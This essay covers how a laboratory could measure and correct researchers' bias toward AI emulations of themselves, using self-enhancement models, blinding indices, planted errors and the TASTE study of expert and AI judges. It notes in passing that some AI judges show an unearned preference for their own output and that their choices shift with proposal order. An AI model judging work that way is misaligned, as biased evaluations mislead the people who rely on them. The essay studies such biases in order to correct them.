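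### The excess in unlabelled grades

The resemblance effect comes from the 40 unlabelled memos. The table shows invented average grades for them.

| Grader | A's emulation | B's emulation | C's emulation | D's emulation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 7.5 | 6.2 | 5.8 | 6.0 |
| B | 6.5 | 7.1 | 5.9 | 6.2 |
| C | 6.3 | 6.3 | 6.4 | 6.0 |
| D | 6.4 | 6.4 | 5.8 | 5.7 |

A gives her own emulation 7.5 and the other three 6.0 on average. Her peers give her emulation 6.4 and the others 6.1. The excess in her grade is therefore

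$$(7.5 - 6.0) - (6.4 - 6.1) = 1.2$$

The peers' figure of 6.1 leaves out the grades that B, C and D gave their own emulations. Including those grades would raise the figure to 6.2 and A's excess to 1.3. The error would be larger if all the peers strongly favoured their own emulations.

By the same calculation, B and C each have an excess of about two thirds of a point, and D has one of −0.4. C grades his own emulation only slightly higher than the others (6.4 against 6.2), but he still overrates it about as much as B overrates hers, because his peers think it is the worst of the four. D underrates his own emulation, so his grades need the opposite correction.

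Real grades would be much noisier. Grading 40 unlabelled memos would take each researcher 20 hours, at half an hour per memo. Even then, if each grade contains random error with a spread of one point, A's excess could plausibly be anywhere between 0.4 and 2.0.

The laboratory can get a clearer answer about the group by adding up the four grades that researchers gave their own emulations, which total 26.7. There are 24 ways to pair the four graders with the four emulations, and in this table the true pairing, which matches each researcher with their own emulation, has the highest total. Every pairing uses each grader and each emulation once, so generous graders and good emulations don't affect the comparison. If it made no difference whose emulation was whose, the true pairing would have the highest total one time in 24, or about 4%.

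The choice of peers also affects the excess. If B, C and D share A's approach, they will also favour her emulation, and subtracting their grades will hide part of the resemblance effect. If they are her rivals and mark her emulation down, her excess will look too large.

### Leniency, merit and what remains

Psychologists developed a similar method for studying how people rate themselves. Kwan, John and colleagues (2004) noticed that researchers had defined self-enhancement, an overly positive view of oneself, in two ways. By one definition, people self-enhance if they rate themselves higher than they rate others, and by the other, if they rate themselves higher than others rate them.

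Kwan, Diaz and colleagues (2011), in *Self as the Target and the Perceiver*, use an imaginary singer, Avani, to show how the definitions can conflict. After an audition, she tells her three friends that she was bad but they were much worse. The judges give her 10 out of 10. She self-enhances by the first definition because she rates herself above her friends, but she is too modest by the second because the judges rate her higher than she rates herself.

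The 2004 method divides a person's rating of herself into parts:

$$X_{ss} = P_s + T_s + R_{ss} + C_s$$

Here $X_{ss}$ is her rating of herself, $P_s$ is how leniently she rates people in general, $T_s$ is how favourably other people rate her, and $C_s$ is a constant. The remainder, $R_{ss}$, is her particular view of herself, and only this part counts as self-enhancement.

A's grade for her emulation can be divided the same way. Her peers give the other emulations 6.1, which serves as the constant. A gives those emulations 6.0, so her leniency is −0.1. Her peers give her emulation 6.4, so its merit is +0.3. If she had no special view of her emulation, she would give it $6.1 - 0.1 + 0.3 = 6.3$. She gives it 7.5, which leaves the 1.2 points already calculated.

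| Comparison | Result | What distorts it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A's grade for her emulation minus her grade for the others | 1.5 | Her emulation's merit |
| A's grade for her emulation minus her peers' grade for it | 1.1 | Her severity |
| A's grade for her emulation minus what leniency and merit predict | 1.2 | Neither |

The psychologist David Kenny, who co-wrote the 2004 paper, later refined the method. Subtracting all of a person's leniency and merit assumes that both affect her self-rating as strongly as they affect the other ratings. Kenny (2021) reports that in 24 studies with 2,992 participants, leniency had on average only 0.79 of that effect, and merit 0.64. With these weights, A's excess is 1.29 instead of 1.2.

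The correction is larger for an unusually good or bad emulation. Suppose an emulation's merit is +2, but this raises the grade its original gives it by only 0.64 of that, or 1.28 points. Subtracting the full merit from the grade makes her look 0.72 points too modest, and makes the original of an emulation with a merit of −2 look 0.72 points too generous, though neither has a special bias. The same statistical problem complicated the Dunning-Kruger results. The weights come from ratings of people, mostly of their personalities, so a laboratory would have to estimate its own.

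Kenny also discusses whether this kind of bias is stable. In a study of college residents, people's particular views of themselves correlated at about 0.80 from one occasion to the next. The average correlation between different traits was only 0.03, though he calls this result tentative. If the same pattern holds for research grades, a laboratory could measure A's excess once and use it to correct her later grades, but her excess for novelty would barely predict her excess for correctness.

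### Bias or insight?

Part of the 1.2 points may be deserved. Suppose A's emulation drops an assumption from a proof in a single line. A has spent months on the problem and knows that this assumption has blocked every earlier attempt, so she gives the memo a 9. Her peers overlook the line and give it a 6. The method would count all three points as excess, even though A's grade is right. Kenny similarly argues that self-ratings may contain valid information that only the person has.

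But privileged information doesn't always make people better judges of themselves. Kenny describes a model by the psychologist Simine Vazire in which people judge their own hard-to-see traits more accurately than others do, but are less accurate than others about traits that are flattering to have, such as intelligence. The quality of a technical memo is both hard to see and flattering to its author.

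A laboratory can learn more by using questions whose answers it already knows, for example from unpublished experiments. Suppose A's emulation reaches the right answer in half of its memos. The table shows three ways A could have an average excess of 1.2.

| Explanation | Excess on right memos | Excess on wrong memos |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A sees merit that her peers miss | 2.4 | 0 |
| A likes whatever resembles her work | 1.2 | 1.2 |
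| A shares her emulation's mistakes | 0.4 | 2.0 |

The average is the same in all three cases, so only a comparison with the right answers can tell them apart. A real researcher would probably show a mixture of the three. The laboratory also has to make sure that neither the graders nor the emulations have seen the answers, and in conceptual research it will have few questions with known answers that meet this condition.

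Planted errors help when nobody knows the right answer. An editor makes two versions of a memo, one of which contains a deliberate mistake, such as a test set in which all the lies are longer than the honest answers. The laboratory randomly gives each grader one version. Since the versions are otherwise identical, the difference between their average grades shows how much the mistake lowers the grade.

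Suppose such mistakes lower B, C and D's grades by two points, whichever emulation wrote the memo. They also lower A's grades by two points for memos by her colleagues' emulations, but by only 0.8 for memos by her own. Her leniency can't be insight, because the editor put the mistake there. To find the cause, the laboratory can ask graders to list the flaws they noticed. If A lists the mistake but hardly lowers the grade, she is excusing it. If she doesn't list it, she probably missed it.

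The editor should plant some mistakes that A has made in print and some that she would never make, because the problem of shared errors described earlier applies only to the first kind. However, a mistake that an editor can insert neatly may be easier to find than one that arose from the argument itself. The editor could also be wrong about what counts as a mistake. In conceptual work, A might reasonably defend a step that the editor thought was invalid.

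Planted errors also can't show that A sees merit her peers miss. To test this, she could write down her reasons for a high grade, and her peers could regrade the memo after reading them. If they raise their grades because they now understand the line about the assumption, she probably noticed something real. But they may also be deferring to a persuasive colleague, so it is better if her reasons don't mention whose emulation might have written the memo.

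The most convincing evidence is later outcomes, such as the result of running an experiment that a memo proposes. The laboratory would have to run experiments from some memos that A graded low as well as those she graded high, or it would never learn about the good ideas she rejected. This could take months, and a failed experiment might reflect bad execution rather than a bad idea.

### Did the blinding work?

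Medical researchers have a similar problem when a patient works out whether she is taking the drug or the placebo. The usual check is to ask patients to guess, although *Towards a proposal for assessment of blinding success in clinical trials* (2009) reports that researchers overlook it more often than not. Bang, Ni and Davis (2004), in *Assessment of blinding in clinical trials*, proposed an index for scoring the guesses. For each group of patients,

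$$\text{Bang's index} = \frac{\text{correct guesses} - \text{wrong guesses}}{\text{all answers, including "don't know"}}$$

The index runs from −1 (every guess wrong) to 1 (every guess right). In a trial with two equal groups, random guessing gives an index of about 0 in each group.

Suppose A says whether she thinks each unlabelled memo came from her emulation.

| Source of the memo | "Mine" | "Not mine" | "Don't know" | Bang's index |
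| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A's emulation (10 memos) | 6 | 2 | 2 | 0.4 |
| Other emulations (30 memos) | 3 | 21 | 6 | 0.6 |

Her index of 0.4 for her own emulation's memos can't be compared directly with her 0.6 for the others, because only a quarter of the memos are hers. If she guessed at random, saying "mine" a quarter of the time, her index would be −0.5 for her own emulation's memos and 0.5 for the others. So 0.4 is far above chance, while 0.6 is only slightly above it. Adding the two figures avoids this problem, since random guessing gives a total of 0 whatever proportion of memos she claims. Her total is 1.0, so the blinding has partly failed.

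Petroff, Bacak and colleagues (2024) argue that this index and another common one have considerable weaknesses, and propose an alternative. Researchers also disagree about whether to test blinding at all. CONSORT, a widely used standard for reporting clinical trials, included such tests in 2001 but later dropped them on the grounds that they can lead researchers to wrong conclusions about why blinding failed. Webster and colleagues agree with this reasoning.

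A patient who recovers may guess that she took the drug, even if nothing else revealed it. Similarly, A may think a memo is good and conclude that it must be hers. Suppose the six memos she correctly claimed have an average grade of 8.0, and her emulation's other four have an average of 6.75. The 1.25-point gap could arise because recognising a memo raises her grade, but the same gap would appear if she graded every memo fairly and then claimed the ones she liked.

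If the three memos she wrongly claimed are among the best by her colleagues' emulations, her guesses probably depend partly on quality. A better test is to have her guess which short extracts came from her emulation, using extracts that give her little to like or dislike, such as a description of how an experiment was set up. She should do this only after she has finished grading, because if she expects to be asked, she will look for her emulation in every memo.

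Even perfect blinding would leave the resemblance effect, as the accent experiment suggests.

### Remedies and their costs

If A recognises her emulation by its wording, the laboratory can have someone rewrite all the memos in a neutral style. Similar rewriting reduced some AI judges' unearned preference for their own output. It also helps show where the bias comes from. If A's excess falls from 1.2 to 0.7 when she grades rewritten memos, her own way of writing accounts for about half a point. But a rewriter can easily turn "this works if the model is honest" into "this works", so a second person has to compare the versions. Rewriting also makes the grades less useful as a measure of fidelity, because the way A argues and expresses doubt is part of what her emulation should imitate.

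Waiting is simpler, and it helped the people in Kim and Newman's study who were choosing among their own ideas. It might also help A if she tuned her emulation herself. But she would still hold the same opinions, and by then the laboratory might have replaced the emulation.

Fixed criteria prevent a grader from changing her standard to suit the memo she likes. Sedikides and Gregg point out in *Self-Enhancement* (2008) that people tend to define virtues by the traits they have themselves. The laboratory should therefore fix the criteria and their weights before anyone sees a memo. All four researchers should agree on them, because A could otherwise build her preferences into the criteria. The drawback is that a memo gets no credit under strict criteria for being valuable in a way nobody anticipated.

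Warning A about her bias is easy but probably won't reduce it much. People tend to think they are less biased than others, which is called the bias blind spot. In *The bias blind spot*, Pronin, Lin and Ross (2002) found this tendency when people compared themselves with the average American, with classmates and with fellow travellers at an airport. In a follow-up study, people who had rated themselves better than average read a description of how this bias could have affected them, but still insisted that their ratings were accurate and objective.

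Pronin, Gilovich and Ross (2004), in *Objectivity in the Eye of the Beholder*, give two reasons for this. When people wonder whether they are biased, they examine their own thoughts and find sound reasons for their opinion, since bias seldom leaves a trace they could notice. They also assume that they see things as they are, so when someone disagrees, they conclude the other person is biased.

If the laboratory tells A that she grades her emulation 1.2 points too high, she can review her reasons, find them convincing and decide that her peers missed something. She could be right, since peers sometimes do miss things. Planted errors would probably persuade her more, because the laboratory could show her a mistake that she overlooked in her own emulation's memo but caught in a colleague's.

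### Can outside graders replace her?

A laboratory could also ignore A's grades and use only those of her peers. This removes her bias, but it also loses anything that only she can see, and none of the remaining graders knows what she would have written. The peers may also have their own interests.

Ma, Riener and Xu (2024), in *Evaluating Yourself and Your Peers*, studied 2,386 first-year economics students in China who graded one another's contributions to group projects. A student's mark depended on how her average grade compared with the highest in her group. In two of the three years, students also graded themselves. They gave themselves higher grades than they gave others. Many grades were the highest possible, which suggests collusion. The study also shows theoretically that when students can't grade themselves, those who care only about their marks do best by grading everyone else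 as low as possible.

The four researchers would have the same incentive if the laboratory planned to run thousands of copies of whichever emulation won. They could mark one another's emulations down, or agree to grade generously. The laboratory could avoid this by recruiting peers who have no emulation in the contest, but it would lose the symmetry of the design and need more experts.

Experts may also disagree too much for a few of them to be a reliable reference. The best evidence about AI safety research comes from *TASTE* (2026), in which Baig, Joren and Benton had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 short research proposals, three in answer to each of 45 questions. Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience graded the proposals from 1 to 5, with four researchers per question. Each researcher then discussed the proposals with a partner and could revise their grades. Baig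 and colleagues measured how often a researcher's preference between two proposals matched the preferences of the other pair assigned to that question.

| Preferences compared | Agreement |
| --- | --- |
| All preferences, before discussion | 53% |
| All preferences, after discussion | 49% |
| Strong confidence, before discussion | 59% |
| Strong confidence, after discussion | 68% |

The researchers' first preferences agreed at a rate close to the 50% expected by chance. Discussion seems to have helped only when the researcher was strongly confident, and that result comes from just 65 comparisons. The researchers had detailed criteria, so fixed criteria alone don't produce agreement.

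Baig and colleagues also recorded the discussions to find out why people disagreed. In 23% of cases, the researchers had different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would work in new situations. In 21%, they valued importance, tractability and novelty differently. In 17%, one of them had misread the proposal, and in 9%, one of them didn't know about relevant earlier work. They had only about six minutes per proposal before the discussion, so slower grading might prevent some of the misreadings, but it wouldn't settle disagreements about how much importance, tractability and novelty should count.

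In the crossed design, A's excess of 1.2 could therefore be ordinary taste. *The Atomic Structure of Interpersonal Perception* (2020) illustrates such taste with one person's opinion of Beyoncé's talent, which can differ from other listeners' opinions. If A's grades for B's and C's emulations also differ from the peers' grades by more than a point, her grade for her own emulation is not unusual. The laboratory should compare her excess for her own emulation with her excess for each of the others, and recruit more than three peers if it can.

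AI judges would be a cheaper kind of outside grader. To test them, Baig and colleagues built a benchmark of 92 pairs of proposals for which a researcher had a clear preference, meaning that the researcher had graded the two at least two points apart and was strongly confident after discussion. They estimate that other experienced researchers agree with the researcher 77% of the time on these easier pairs. The table shows how often some of the 19 models they tested predicted the researcher's preference.

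| Judge | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| Experienced researchers (estimate) | 77% |
| Fable 5 | 60% |
| Kimi K3 | 59% |
| Opus 5 | 51% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 48% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 41% |

Only Fable 5 did better than chance, and the margin was small. Some models improved when they were also given examples of the researchers' earlier grades (Kimi K3 reached 66%), but others got worse. Many models' choices also depended on which proposal came first.

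This was also a small test of emulation, because the main version asked the models to predict the taste of one researcher, identified only by a code, instead of giving their own opinion. Fable 5 scored 60% either way, while Opus 5 did better when it gave its own opinion (62%). The models were given none of the researcher's papers, so an emulation trained on those papers might do better. When models saw a researcher's earlier grades, they often relied on simple rules, such as checking which techniques that person liked.

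The researchers' preferences don't establish which proposals are best, and one of the ten researchers supplied 38 of the 92. A model could therefore lose points for disagreeing with that person's taste, or score highly by imitating it without being any better at judging research. Baig and colleagues reduced this problem by checking the preferences against other researchers, but they didn't carry out the proposals to see which worked.
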